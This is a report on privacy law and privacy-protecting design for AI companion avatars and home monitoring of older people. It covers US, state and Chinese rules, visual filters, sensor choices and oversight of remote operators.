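Federal wiretapping law generally allows a person to record a conversation if one participant consents. About a dozen states, including Washington and California, require everyone's consent when the conversation is private. Legislators wrote these laws with telephones and hidden microphones in mind, and the laws are harder to apply to an avatar that listens all day.

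When a woman knowingly talks to her avatar, her consent is usually enough to make the recording lawful. If the avatar also records a neighbour talking with her, her consent is enough under federal law but not under Washington State law. If she leaves the room and two visitors discuss her health, the recording could break federal law too, because neither visitor may have consented. Her son could also break federal law by hiding the device in her kitchen, because he is not part of the conversations it records. Owning or paying for the device does not give him the right to record other people's conversations.

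In Washington State, a participant can obtain consent by announcing to everyone that the conversation is about to be recorded, provided the recording includes the announcement. The woman could make this announcement as visitors sit down, but she would have to remember to do so each time.

These laws mostly concern sound, so they generally do not cover a silent camera. Other state laws prohibit secretly filming people who are undressed. A family that wants to watch for falls can reduce its legal risk by turning off the microphone, but a conversational avatar cannot work without one.

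### Stricter rules in nursing homes

More than a dozen states regulate cameras that residents or their families put in nursing-home rooms. Illinois, which has one of the more detailed laws, requires written consent from the resident and any roommate before monitoring begins. Either can set conditions, such as turning the device off while she dresses, and can withdraw consent later. If the roommate refuses, the nursing home must make a reasonable attempt to accommodate the resident who wants monitoring, for example by offering a different room.

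A relative may consent for a resident if her doctor has found that she cannot understand the decision and she has not objected. Unless the relative is her guardian or holds a power of attorney, the relative must also explain the device to her and ask whether she wants it, with an employee present. The law covers devices that record or transmit sound as well as video, so it seems to apply to many avatars.

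No comparable procedure exists for private homes. A woman with dementia has a right to refuse a camera in her nursing-home room, but her daughter can put one in her bedroom at home without a form or a witness. A husband who shares that bedroom also has less formal protection than a nursing-home roommate. Legislators have reasons for the difference, since nursing homes house strangers together and have staff to handle paperwork. But an older woman is no less exposed at home, where fewer people would notice if she objected.

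### State laws on AI companions

Twelve US states have passed laws on AI companions, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force when they published their review on 1 September 2026. They expected those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington to take effect in 2027. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* gives an earlier date for Connecticut, 1 October 2026, so that law may already apply. Washington's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

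Most of these laws cover software that seems human and keeps up a relationship over many conversations, which describes an AI-run avatar well. California exempts a stand-alone voice assistant only if it neither sustains a relationship nor produces replies likely to arouse emotion. A smart speaker that plays the radio may be exempt, but a companion that asks about yesterday's hospital visit would not be. As in the EU, a pet whose words come from a remote worker probably falls outside these rules.

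Adults do get some protection. All twelve laws require companies to disclose that the companion is an AI, to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or mention self-harm, and to refer those users to help. Washington will also require companies to prevent companions from claiming to be human to any user. California lets users sue over violations. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

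Ten of the states add stronger protections for minors, which generally include measures against emotional manipulation and dependence. Tobey and colleagues describe no equivalent for older people. A companion that makes a lonely 15-year-old feel guilty about leaving could break a rule that would not apply if the user were 84. The common requirements they identify also barely address privacy. A company could disclose that its companion is an AI, respond well to talk of suicide, and still keep every conversation for years.

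### China's rules for human-like AI

Unlike the American states, China specifically addresses older users in its rules on AI companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025. On 10 April 2026, it and four other government bodies issued the final Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, the rules cover AI services that imitate a person's character and communication style and offer continuing emotional interaction. They explicitly include companionship by voice or video, so they clearly cover an AI-run home avatar. Customer-service and question-answering tools are exempt if they don't offer continuing emotional interaction.

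China's government encourages companies to expand AI companion and emotional interaction services for older people. Providers must guide older users in healthy use, warn them prominently about risks, and answer their questions and requests for help promptly. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes these as enhanced protections, but they are much vaguer than the rules for minors, which include usage limits and parental controls.

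The regulator had proposed more specific protections in Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), the notice that contains the draft. Several changed before the rules became final:

| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional state | Assess users' emotions and how dependent they are on the service | Identify safety risks, and respond on discovering extreme mood swings or signs of dependence |
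| Stated plans for suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes, for example by offering help, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Emergency contacts | Required for minors and older people | Among the details that providers must ask users for as necessary |
| Imitating an older user's relatives | Banned | No specific ban |
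| Training AI on conversations | Separate consent for all conversation data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Users' control of past conversations | Delete | Copy and delete |

Without the ban on imitating relatives, a company could offer a widow an avatar that talks like her late husband. Some widows would find that comforting, and a ban would deny them that choice. But few imitations would give a company more influence over a lonely customer, and only the general bans on manipulation and on encouraging emotional dependence would protect her.

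The change to the rules on training data favours companies. Chinese firms had normally trained on conversations unless users opted out, and Singer and Sheehan correctly predicted that the regulator might soften the proposed ban. Under the final rules, a company needs separate consent to train on a woman's account of her diagnosis but not on her opinion of a television drama. Much of what people tell a companion falls between these two examples, so the company must either examine conversations to sort them or ask for consent to use them all.

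The rules on conversation data are otherwise fairly strict. Providers must encrypt the data or protect it in other ways, and cannot give it to third parties unless the law provides for it or the user clearly agrees. A company would therefore need a woman's agreement, or another legal basis, to send her daughter a summary of the conversations. It must also stop the service when the woman asks by voice, and must not prolong the conversation to prevent her from leaving.

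The same rules ban companions from producing content that incites people to overthrow the state or conflicts with "socialist core values", and require providers to keep network logs. The rules restrict companies' use of an older person's conversations far more than the government's.

The fines are small. A serious violation carries a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about US$15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if it harms someone's life or health. A large company would worry more about an order to stop the service. Companies must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover their protections for older people.

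A separate set of Chinese rules may eventually apply to avatars that look human. *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (Li, 2026) describes an April draft on virtual figures that simulate how people look and behave. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), consultation closed on 6 May and the responses were still under review.

### A duty to notice distress

The final Chinese rules no longer tell providers to assess users' emotions, but they require providers to identify safety risks promptly and to cover in each safety assessment how they recognise users in extreme states. A company must notice distress before it can respond, and software needs some record of a person's earlier moods to recognise an extreme mood swing. A duty to protect users can therefore give a company a reason to monitor everyone's emotions, including those of the many users who are never in danger.

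Providers could read the duty more narrowly. An avatar already has to process a woman's words to answer her, so checking them for a statement that she wants to die intrudes little further on her privacy. The Chinese rules require a provider to contact someone only when danger to life is clearly evident or the user faces or has suffered a major financial loss. On this reading, a provider would not need to analyse her face or tone of voice. But the duty to respond to extreme moods depends less on what she says, and a cautious provider might analyse her voice too. That analysis would make the avatar a high-risk system in the EU.

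A proposal for defining "emotional interaction" could have the opposite effect. Singer and Sheehan report that Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese standards, suggested three criteria: active emotion recognition, replies that depend on its results, and a structured empathetic style. A conversation would count if it met two of them. A companion without emotion recognition could meet only the last, so a company could avoid the rules, including the duty to respond to distress, by leaving emotion recognition out.

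American companion laws also require monitoring, but mainly of what people express, and the usual response is to refer the user to a crisis service. The Chinese rules require the company to tell someone else. That could save a person who lives alone and would never call a helpline, but it also makes mistakes more serious. If 100,000 users each talked to their avatar once a day, and the software wrongly detected an emergency in one conversation in a thousand, the company would have 100 false alarms a day.

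The draft's requirement for a human to take over the conversation carried a different risk. Singer and Sheehan cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who pointed out that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. The final rules give companies more freedom in how they intervene. In an interview in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Xin Yanyan of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance said that how to balance users' autonomy against necessary protection remains a key question for the system.

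Age is also a crude guide to who needs that protection. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for relying on a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups and propose adding mental condition. This would direct help towards a woman of 58 with early dementia and away from a healthy woman of 85 who doesn't want it. But the company would then have to find out which users have dementia by asking them, obtaining their medical records or inferring it from how they talk.

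Contacting a relative can also endanger an older person. If a woman tells her avatar that her son has emptied her savings account, the company must promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact because she has suffered a major financial loss. That person may well be her son.

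## Design safeguards and how well they work

Most of these laws govern what companies and relatives do with an older person's words after a device has captured them. Engineers can act earlier by limiting what the device captures, keeps and shows. Building in these limits from the start, instead of adding them later as policy, is called privacy by design. *A Methodological Approach to Privacy by Design* (Colonna and Mihailidis, 2020) repeats a common complaint that it is "more a concept than a technique", because engineers get little guidance on turning a legal principle into a working product.

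Their own method distinguishes five places where a safeguard can act. Suppose a camera faces a woman in her nightgown. A safeguard at the sensor stops the camera from taking the picture. If the picture is taken, a safeguard at the model keeps it secure while software analyses it, one at the system limits what the company stores, and one at the user interface changes what her daughter sees on her phone. Protection at the user level depends on what the woman and the people around her know and do.

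The earlier a safeguard acts, the more people it protects an older woman from. If the avatar has no camera, the company, hackers and her daughter can't use it to see her undress. Blurring the picture on her daughter's phone protects her only from whoever is looking at the phone. But an avatar without a camera also can't provide a picture to help someone find her after a fall.

### Sensors that capture less

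An avatar can hold a conversation without a camera. It can't make video calls or do anything else that depends on seeing the user's face, but other sensors can replace some of the camera's other functions. *State of the Art of Audio- and Video-Based Solutions for AAL* (2022) describes an experiment in which software inferred whether people were sitting, standing or walking from how their bodies disturbed a Wi-Fi signal. Wi-Fi alone was right 95.8% of the time, a camera alone 95%, and the two together 97.5%. In poor light, the camera's accuracy fell to 46.7%. The test involved two volunteers in a conference room, and a cluttered flat with pets would be much harder. Wi-Fi also passes through walls, and visitors would see no sign that it was monitoring them.

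A depth camera measures how far away each point in a room is, so it can show a person's outline without their face, skin or clothes. *Attitudes and perspectives of older adults on technologies for assessing frailty* (Bian, Ye and colleagues, 2021) describes three focus groups in which researchers in Toronto presented ten kinds of home monitoring to 15 people aged 65 to 85. Fourteen were uncomfortable with an ordinary camera at home, but all 15 were more positive about a depth camera. One participant would not have minded one in the bedroom, because "you can't see what I'm wearing, and you can't see my face".

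None of the participants had lived with the device, and Bian and colleagues recruited partly through a Canadian network for technology and ageing, whose contacts probably like gadgets more than most people do. The participants also seem to have discussed the ordinary camera first, which would make later options look better. The preference for the depth camera is still so lopsided that a maker who wants to detect falls with an ordinary camera should have to explain why a depth camera would not do.

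An outline can still reveal a lot about someone's health. The 2022 review describes a depth camera that continuously measured older people's walking speed and stride at home so that nursing staff could respond to a rising risk of falls. It also cites research in which people over 70 who walked slower than 0.8 metres a second fell twice as often as others, and research linking changes in walking speed to cognitive decline. Someone who accepts a depth camera because it doesn't show what she is wearing may not realise that it can record signs of her becoming frail.

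Some cameras stop capturing when a person makes a certain gesture or wears a certain token. Mujirishvili and colleagues list these among the safeguards that act at the sensor, along with a wearable infrared light that obscures the image. A care worker could wear such a token on her uniform. But these safeguards require effort from the person who wants privacy, and a camera has to detect a token before it can respond.

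The usual safeguard for sound is a wake word. The device discards audio until it detects the word, so conversations in which nobody says it stay private. But a television can activate the device by mistake, and once activated, the device picks up everyone in the room. Push-to-talk is stricter because the microphone stays off until the user presses a button, but someone who has fallen may be unable to reach the button, and someone with dementia may forget what it is for.

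Neither method suits an avatar that starts conversations. Its maker could get some of the same protection by using a simple motion sensor to detect that the older person has come in, having the avatar speak first, and turning on the microphone only for the person's answer.

### Keeping the analysis at home

Processing raw recordings on the device means they can't be intercepted on the way to the company, or stolen or misused once there. It doesn't protect the data derived from them that the device sends out. Some of Amazon's Echo speakers once had a setting that turned speech into text inside the speaker, but they still sent the text to Amazon. The company withdrew the setting in March 2025 as it introduced a more capable version of Alexa. A family that chooses an avatar for its local processing should ask whether a software update could move it elsewhere.

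Small computers can now do much of this work. The filtering system that Mujirishvili and colleagues tested in Italy ran live on a compact computer board, while an earlier version's models were so slow that it had to process video afterwards. Speech recognition and modest language models also run on home hardware. The most capable language models still need a data centre, so a maker who wants the best conversation will send at least the transcript there.

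Research on recognising what people are doing while hiding who they are is further from the home. Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition*, reviewed 32 papers and found that researchers had hardly tested real-time use on such devices. They give rough figures for three approaches:

| Approach | Correct recognition of actions | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|
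| Reduce the person to a moving skeleton | About 85% | Removes appearance but keeps movement |
| Train software to strip out private details | About 80% | Moderate |
| Add mathematically calibrated noise | Often below 70% | Gives a formal guarantee |

These papers used different datasets and measured privacy in different ways, so small differences between the rows mean little. Fewer than 15% of the papers checked whether a method still worked on a different dataset. An error rate of 15% or more would be serious in a device that has to tell a fall from someone sitting down heavily.

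A cryptographic method called blind vision lets an outside company's software analyse an image without the company learning what is in it. An avatar could then use a powerful computer elsewhere without the user having to trust that computer's owner, but the method needs far more computing than ordinary analysis, so it is poorly suited to live conversation. Federated learning lets a company improve its software without pooling everyone's recordings. Each device trains the model on its own user's data and sends back only the resulting changes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend it for care robots for this reason, although the changes can sometimes reveal something about the data behind them.

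Software can also disguise a voice before the sound leaves home, by giving the speaker an artificial pitch and timbre while keeping her words. This makes it harder to match a stolen clip to another recording of her, but she still identifies herself if she mentions her street, her doctor and her son. VoicePrivacy, a research contest, asked entrants in 2024 to hide the speaker's identity but preserve the emotion in the voice. Software could still label her as sad if the disguise met that standard. The organisers then ran a contest for attackers, and the best entries recognised disguised speakers more reliably than the standard attack did. A company that has tested its disguise only against the standard attack will therefore overestimate how well it protects speakers.

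### Storing and sharing less

A device can avoid storing most of what it captures by using a buffer, a short memory that it continually overwrites. It saves the last few minutes only if something triggers it, such as a suspected fall. Mujirishvili and colleagues mention one such design, StartleCam, which saved recordings when the wearer's emotions changed. This kind of trigger protects privacy less than one that responds only to falls, because emotional moments may be the ones a person most wants deleted.

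Deleting recordings quickly limits the damage from later mistakes. An intruder could steal 73 times as many days of conversation from a company that keeps recordings for six years as from one that deletes them after 30 days. A company could delete ordinary speech within days but let the user hear any clip that led to an alert before deleting it, so that she still has some chance to dispute a mood label.

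Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues propose that care devices sense only what the task needs, process it locally, turn it into an event such as a missed dose of medicine, send the event only to people the user has agreed to, and then delete the underlying data on a clear schedule. They did not test this advice. How well it protects someone depends on how much the event reveals. A daughter who sees a sleep log instead of the recording still learns about her mother's bad nights. A message every morning that her mother is up and about may reassure her as much while revealing much less.

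Encryption scrambles data so that a thief who copies the files or taps the home Wi-Fi can't read them without the key. If the company holds the key, its employees can still read everything, and so can anyone with a daughter's password. For a video call, the avatar and the daughter's phone can hold the only keys. Conversations with the avatar are harder to protect this way, because a language model on the company's servers ordinarily needs readable text.

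Companies can also limit each kind of worker's access to what the job requires and log who opens what. A nurse, for example, might see missed doses but no transcripts. A log deters people who know that somebody reads it, so someone has to check it for patterns such as the months of viewing alleged at Ring. The older person could also review it, for example by having the avatar tell her each week that her daughter looked in twice and a support worker once.

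### Hiding a person in a picture

Visual privacy filters act at the interface where someone else views the video. Researchers often call the drawn figure in the third row an "avatar", but it is unrelated to a home avatar's on-screen character.

| Filter | How it works | What a viewer can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring | Mixes each point's colour with those around it | Posture, build, hair, skin colour and often nudity |
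| Pixelating | Replaces each small square with its average colour | Much the same, in coarse blocks |
| Drawn figure | Covers the person with a computer-drawn body in the same pose | Posture and movement |
| Removal | Covers the person with a stored picture of the empty room | The room, and objects that she moves |

Blurring protects a face less than it appears to. According to *Privacy Blur* (2025), blurring keeps almost all the information about a face, and an attacker can approximately reverse even the blurs in standard image software. Pixelating a face into large enough squares is irreversible because it discards detail. For example, dividing a 100-by-100-pixel face into ten-by-ten-pixel squares reduces 10,000 values to 100, and a great many faces would produce the same 100.

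However, an attacker may be able to identify someone without reversing the pixelation, by pixelating other photographs of the people who might be in the picture and seeing which matches best. *Privacy Blur* cites work in which software recognised letters and numbers in pixelated documents this way, mostly with smaller squares. A bank letter could be at more risk than the person reading it, especially as a filter that covers only people leaves the letter uncovered.

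Newer methods replace a face with a realistic artificial one. *NullFace* (2025) describes an attempt to undo its own method on photographs. Face-recognition software matched about 0.1% of the altered faces to the right person before the attack and up to 0.35% after it. This is reassuring only for that one attack, by people without access to the method's settings. *HYDRO* (2026) warns that some face-replacement systems preserve traces of identity that could help an attacker reconstruct the original face, and it adds noise to conceal them. Determined attackers study a filter and train their software on filtered pictures, but fewer than 10% of the papers that Ul Amin and colleagues reviewed tested a method against attackers who adapt to it.

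Methods that hide a person's identity can still leave signs of health and emotion detectable, often on purpose. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods partly by how well they preserve expression, gaze and the pulse that software can estimate from tiny changes in skin colour. The look of a filtered face is not a reliable guide to what software can still learn from it. In one example, a visibly noisy face had a pulse score of 0.80, where 1 means that the software's readings did not change, while a face with alterations too small to see scored only 0.57.

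A privacy filter for a home avatar mostly has to hide nudity, distress and mess. Hiding identity is seldom the main problem, because a daughter who opens the camera in her mother's kitchen knows who she is looking at, and the company has the customer's address. Replacing real faces with artificial ones is more useful when a company passes recordings to researchers or uses them to train software.

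Every filter also depends on finding the person in each frame. Padilla-López, Chaaraoui and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Privacy by Context*, point out that one missed frame can compromise privacy for a whole sequence. At 30 frames a second, software that finds the person 99.99% of the time would still miss them in about 11 frames an hour. The system that Mujirishvili and colleagues tested reduces this risk by starting with a picture of the empty room and drawing the filtered person on top. If the software misses the person, they disappear from the picture instead of being exposed. This is better for their privacy but could be worse for their safety if a relative is checking whether they are on the floor.

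### What a daughter sees after a fall

No single filter suits every viewer and every moment. *A Vision-Based System for Intelligent Monitoring* (2014) argues that a care service has nothing to work with if a person conceals everything about herself. The paper proposes privacy by context, in which what the viewer sees changes with the circumstances. Padilla-López and colleagues developed this into a set of rules that the person at home chooses in advance. The rules depend on who is looking and how close they are to the person, as well as on who the person is, whether they are dressed, which room they are in, and what they are doing or what has just happened to them.

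The system has eight views in five levels of protection: the ordinary picture; blurred, pixelated or embossed; a silhouette; a skeleton or drawn figure; and no person at all. An invented user called John sets some rules:

| Who is looking | What is happening | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| His daughter Mary | John is dressed and watching television | The ordinary picture |
| His daughter Mary | John has fallen in the shower, undressed | A silhouette |
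| Alice, his doctor and friend | John is dressed and watching television | No image |
| Mary's husband, Bob | John has fainted while cooking, dressed | A drawn figure |

The published example has no rule for an uneventful shower, so suppose John has chosen to show his daughter Mary nothing during one. At eight o'clock he undresses and turns on the water. The software identifies him, loads his rules, detects that he is naked in the bathroom, and blocks Mary's view. At ten past eight he slips. The software detects the fall and sends Mary an alarm. When she opens the camera, it now shows her a silhouette instead of blocking her view.

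When the software detects a fall, the daughter sees only an outline of her father, which shows that he is on the floor and whether he is moving. The outline hides his nakedness, but it also hides blood and the colour of his face, so she has to call out to him or send somebody. She also sees only an outline if the software mistakes bending to dry his feet for a fall. If it misses a real fall, she gets no alarm and no picture.

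The scheme lets John show his daughter only what he trusts her to see, but it requires many decisions from him. Four viewers, five rooms, four kinds of event, and being dressed or undressed make 160 combinations. Padilla-López and colleagues suggest grouping viewers and events to shorten the task, but most people would still need sensible defaults. The software also needs more information about John to hide him. It must recognise him to find his rules, and detect that he is naked to conceal it. This is much less troubling if the analysis stays in his home, as it does in their design.

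The researchers tested the views by showing 28 people pictures of strangers and asking about details such as hair, clothes and activity. The skeleton hid the most. Blurring and pixelating hid facial expressions well but were worse at hiding other details. The drawn figure scored lower than the skeleton, although both reveal essentially only the pose, apparently because participants described the figure itself. It looked male, so they guessed every man's sex correctly just by describing the figure. Surroundings also revealed some details. One participant guessed from a running track that a person shown as a skeleton was wearing shorts.

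Each altered picture got only about four answers, and the survey used still pictures, not video. The researchers did not test whether viewers could recognise someone they knew, and they acknowledge that in a house with three residents, a viewer shown only a skeleton would still have a one-in-three chance of guessing who it was. The survey is therefore better evidence about hiding clothes and skin than about hiding identity.

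### Trying the filters in Bologna

Mujirishvili and colleagues tested filters of this kind with people who might live with them. Working with an assistive-technology centre in Bologna, Italy, they tested 32 people and analysed data from 29. Thirteen were older adults aged 65 to 87, nearly all living alone and four in sheltered housing. The other 16 worked at the centre as therapists, psychologists, educators, technologists and managers.

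In sessions of 45 to 90 minutes, each person walked about, sat down or used a telephone while a large screen showed them live through each filter. They said what they thought aloud as they did so. They also leaned over as if falling, which made the system drop the filter and show the real picture. Afterwards they were interviewed, ranked the filters and said where they would accept each one. The older adults also said who they would share the pictures with.

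Both groups liked the drawn figure best. Older participants trusted blurring and pixelating least, and one complained that in the pixelated picture "you can still see that it is me". She knew she was looking at herself, but her relatives would probably recognise her too. Many people wanted removal for bedrooms and bathrooms, but about as many older participants ranked it last as near the top. Ginevra, 86, asked how she could know it was really working, since an empty room looks the same whether or not the system is monitoring anyone.

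The staff worried more about privacy than the older people did. Several staff members saw the system as surveillance whichever filter it used, while the biggest obstacle for older participants was cost. Most older participants would accept the system, often on conditions, and two thought it offered more privacy than they needed. Only Maria, 87, rejected it, saying she would like more doctors, not cameras. Health professionals asked to add heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs, while older people wanted to talk to their families or a health centre through the system and to switch it off when they liked.

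These are first impressions from people the centre helped recruit, and several said they would need more time with the system to form an opinion. The study still shows that professionals can misjudge which safeguards older people want, since a designer who consulted only the staff might have added a blood-pressure monitor but no off switch.

Almost everyone welcomed the feature that reveals the real picture after a fall. Older participants wanted it even in the bathroom, where many had just chosen to be invisible. These choices are compatible, since people may reasonably want nobody to see them until they need help. In the test, however, leaning over was enough to trigger the feature. Suppose a woman falls three times a year and the system wrongly detects a fall once a week. It would lift the filter about 55 times a year, and 52 of those would be false alarms, set off by movements such as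 picking up a towel or putting on socks. John's silhouette is a better choice for a bathroom, with the full picture available only if he doesn't answer.

### Lights, eyes, buttons and covers

A safeguard that older people operate themselves has to show them when the device is sensing and let them stop it. The open eyes of care.coach's pet are probably easier to understand than ElliQ's ring of light, because nobody has to learn what they mean. But the eyes can also mislead people, because a pet with closed eyes may wake by itself.

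People often miss indicator lights. In a 2015 American study of laptop webcams by Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues, 45% of participants noticed the camera's light while working on the computer, but only 5% did while doing a paper task in front of it. A larger, clearer indicator worked better in a second experiment. The participants were not chosen for poor sight or memory. An older woman doing a crossword in the same room as her avatar is in a similar position to those doing the paper task, so she will very likely miss a small light.

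A device needs both a visible signal and a sound to show when it is listening, because some users have poor sight and others have poor hearing. A woman with dementia may see and hear the signal but not remember what it means. An installer could check this a week after delivery by turning the microphone on or off at random ten times and asking her each time whether the device can hear her. Someone guessing would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time. The installer should let her rest between questions, and a low score would be a reason to change the signal before concluding that she can't understand the device.

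*Routine Computing* (2026), a review of home sensing, suggests offering different levels of detail about what a system senses, so as not to overwhelm the user. An avatar might say "I'm listening" and, if the user asks for more, explain that the sound goes to the company and that her daughter gets a summary.

A camera cover is the easiest control to check. One of the Bologna technologists suggested a slider because a physical barrier would make her "a hundred percent sure" that the camera could see nothing. Some of the women who tried the pet at home wanted to put tape over the camera for the same reason. The microphone needs its own mute button, preferably one that cuts its power. If the button only tells the software to ignore sound, a fault or a hacker could turn the microphone back on without the user knowing.

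Spoken commands suit people who can't see or reach a button. But a device that responds to "start listening again" has to keep listening while it is paused. The maker should either tell users this or have them press a button to restart it. The device may also repeatedly fail to recognize the command to stop from people whose speech is slurred after a stroke.

Separate settings for each relative let an older woman show her son when she has missed her pills but keep her bad nights private. In Bologna, older participants were generally more willing to give access to people they knew directly. These settings work only if she controls the account, because a son who can log in as his mother can give himself permission to see everything. The avatar could guard against this by announcing each change aloud and asking her to confirm it, though a son in the room could still pressure her to agree.

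### Safeguards that conflict

Hiding someone's face prevents facial emotion recognition only if the filter is applied before the analysis. In the scheme that John uses, software inside the home analyses the original picture and then filters what people see. A similar avatar could show a user's daughter a faceless figure labelled "sad". A user who wants nobody to infer her emotions has to turn off emotion recognition for both her face and her voice, but her family then loses any warning the software might have given.

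Pausing the device protects privacy but can be dangerous. A woman who turns everything off before her bath has no fall detection in a room with a hard, wet floor. Makers can reduce this risk by letting her pause the camera and the conversation while a motion sensor or a pendant with a button keeps working. A pause could also end automatically after an hour, provided the avatar announces that it is listening again. Alerting her daughter to every pause would be a mistake, because she will soon stop pausing the device if she has to explain it each time.

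Padilla-López and colleagues suggest using the removal filter to erase visitors from the picture, which protects people who never agreed to appear in it. The filter would also erase an aide who was hurting the client. Participants in Bologna wanted anonymity, but most also wanted the system to recognise who was in the house. Elena, 73, proposed one colour for people she knew and another for strangers. Her family would then know that a stranger had come without seeing what the visitor looked like, but the software would need to store her friends' faces or builds.

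Many of these conflicts arise because one device serves several purposes. A pendant can call for help after a fall without picking up conversation, and an avatar used only for conversation doesn't need a camera in the bathroom. Two simple devices cost more and look less impressive than one that does both jobs, but an older person can stop using either and keep the other.

### Checking the people who look

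Technical safeguards do little against someone whose job is to watch. Padilla-López and colleagues count abuse by a system's own operators as a danger, along with intrusion from outside. Companies that use remote operators usually start by vetting them, as care.coach does with criminal background checks. Vetting is worth doing, but it can't be the main protection because these checks miss people who have never been caught or who become tempted later, and a worker in another country may be hard to sue.

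Limiting what operators can see is safer because it gives them less to misuse. A worker who only needs to know whether a client is out of bed could see a drawn figure, and would have to enter a reason before viewing the real picture. Mujirishvili and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a fictional caregiver, Fred, who sees the figure unless the client falls. But a worker operating a pet avatar who saw only a drawn figure could not have complimented Jim Anderson on his shave or noticed that a client looked pale.

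When the work requires ordinary video, the company can still block screenshots, hide the client's surname and address, and keep recordings off workers' own computers. These measures don't stop an operator who works at home from photographing the screen with a phone. Supervised offices would make that harder but cost more. Having a second person review random sessions would also make it harder, but it would mean another stranger watching the client.

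Clients and operators also need a way to report problems. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend clear routes for reporting incidents, which care homes can build into existing procedures. In a private home, the obvious route is through the avatar, but a woman who used it to complain about the person operating the pet avatar would be complaining to that person. She needs a phone number that reaches someone else, printed in large type on the device.
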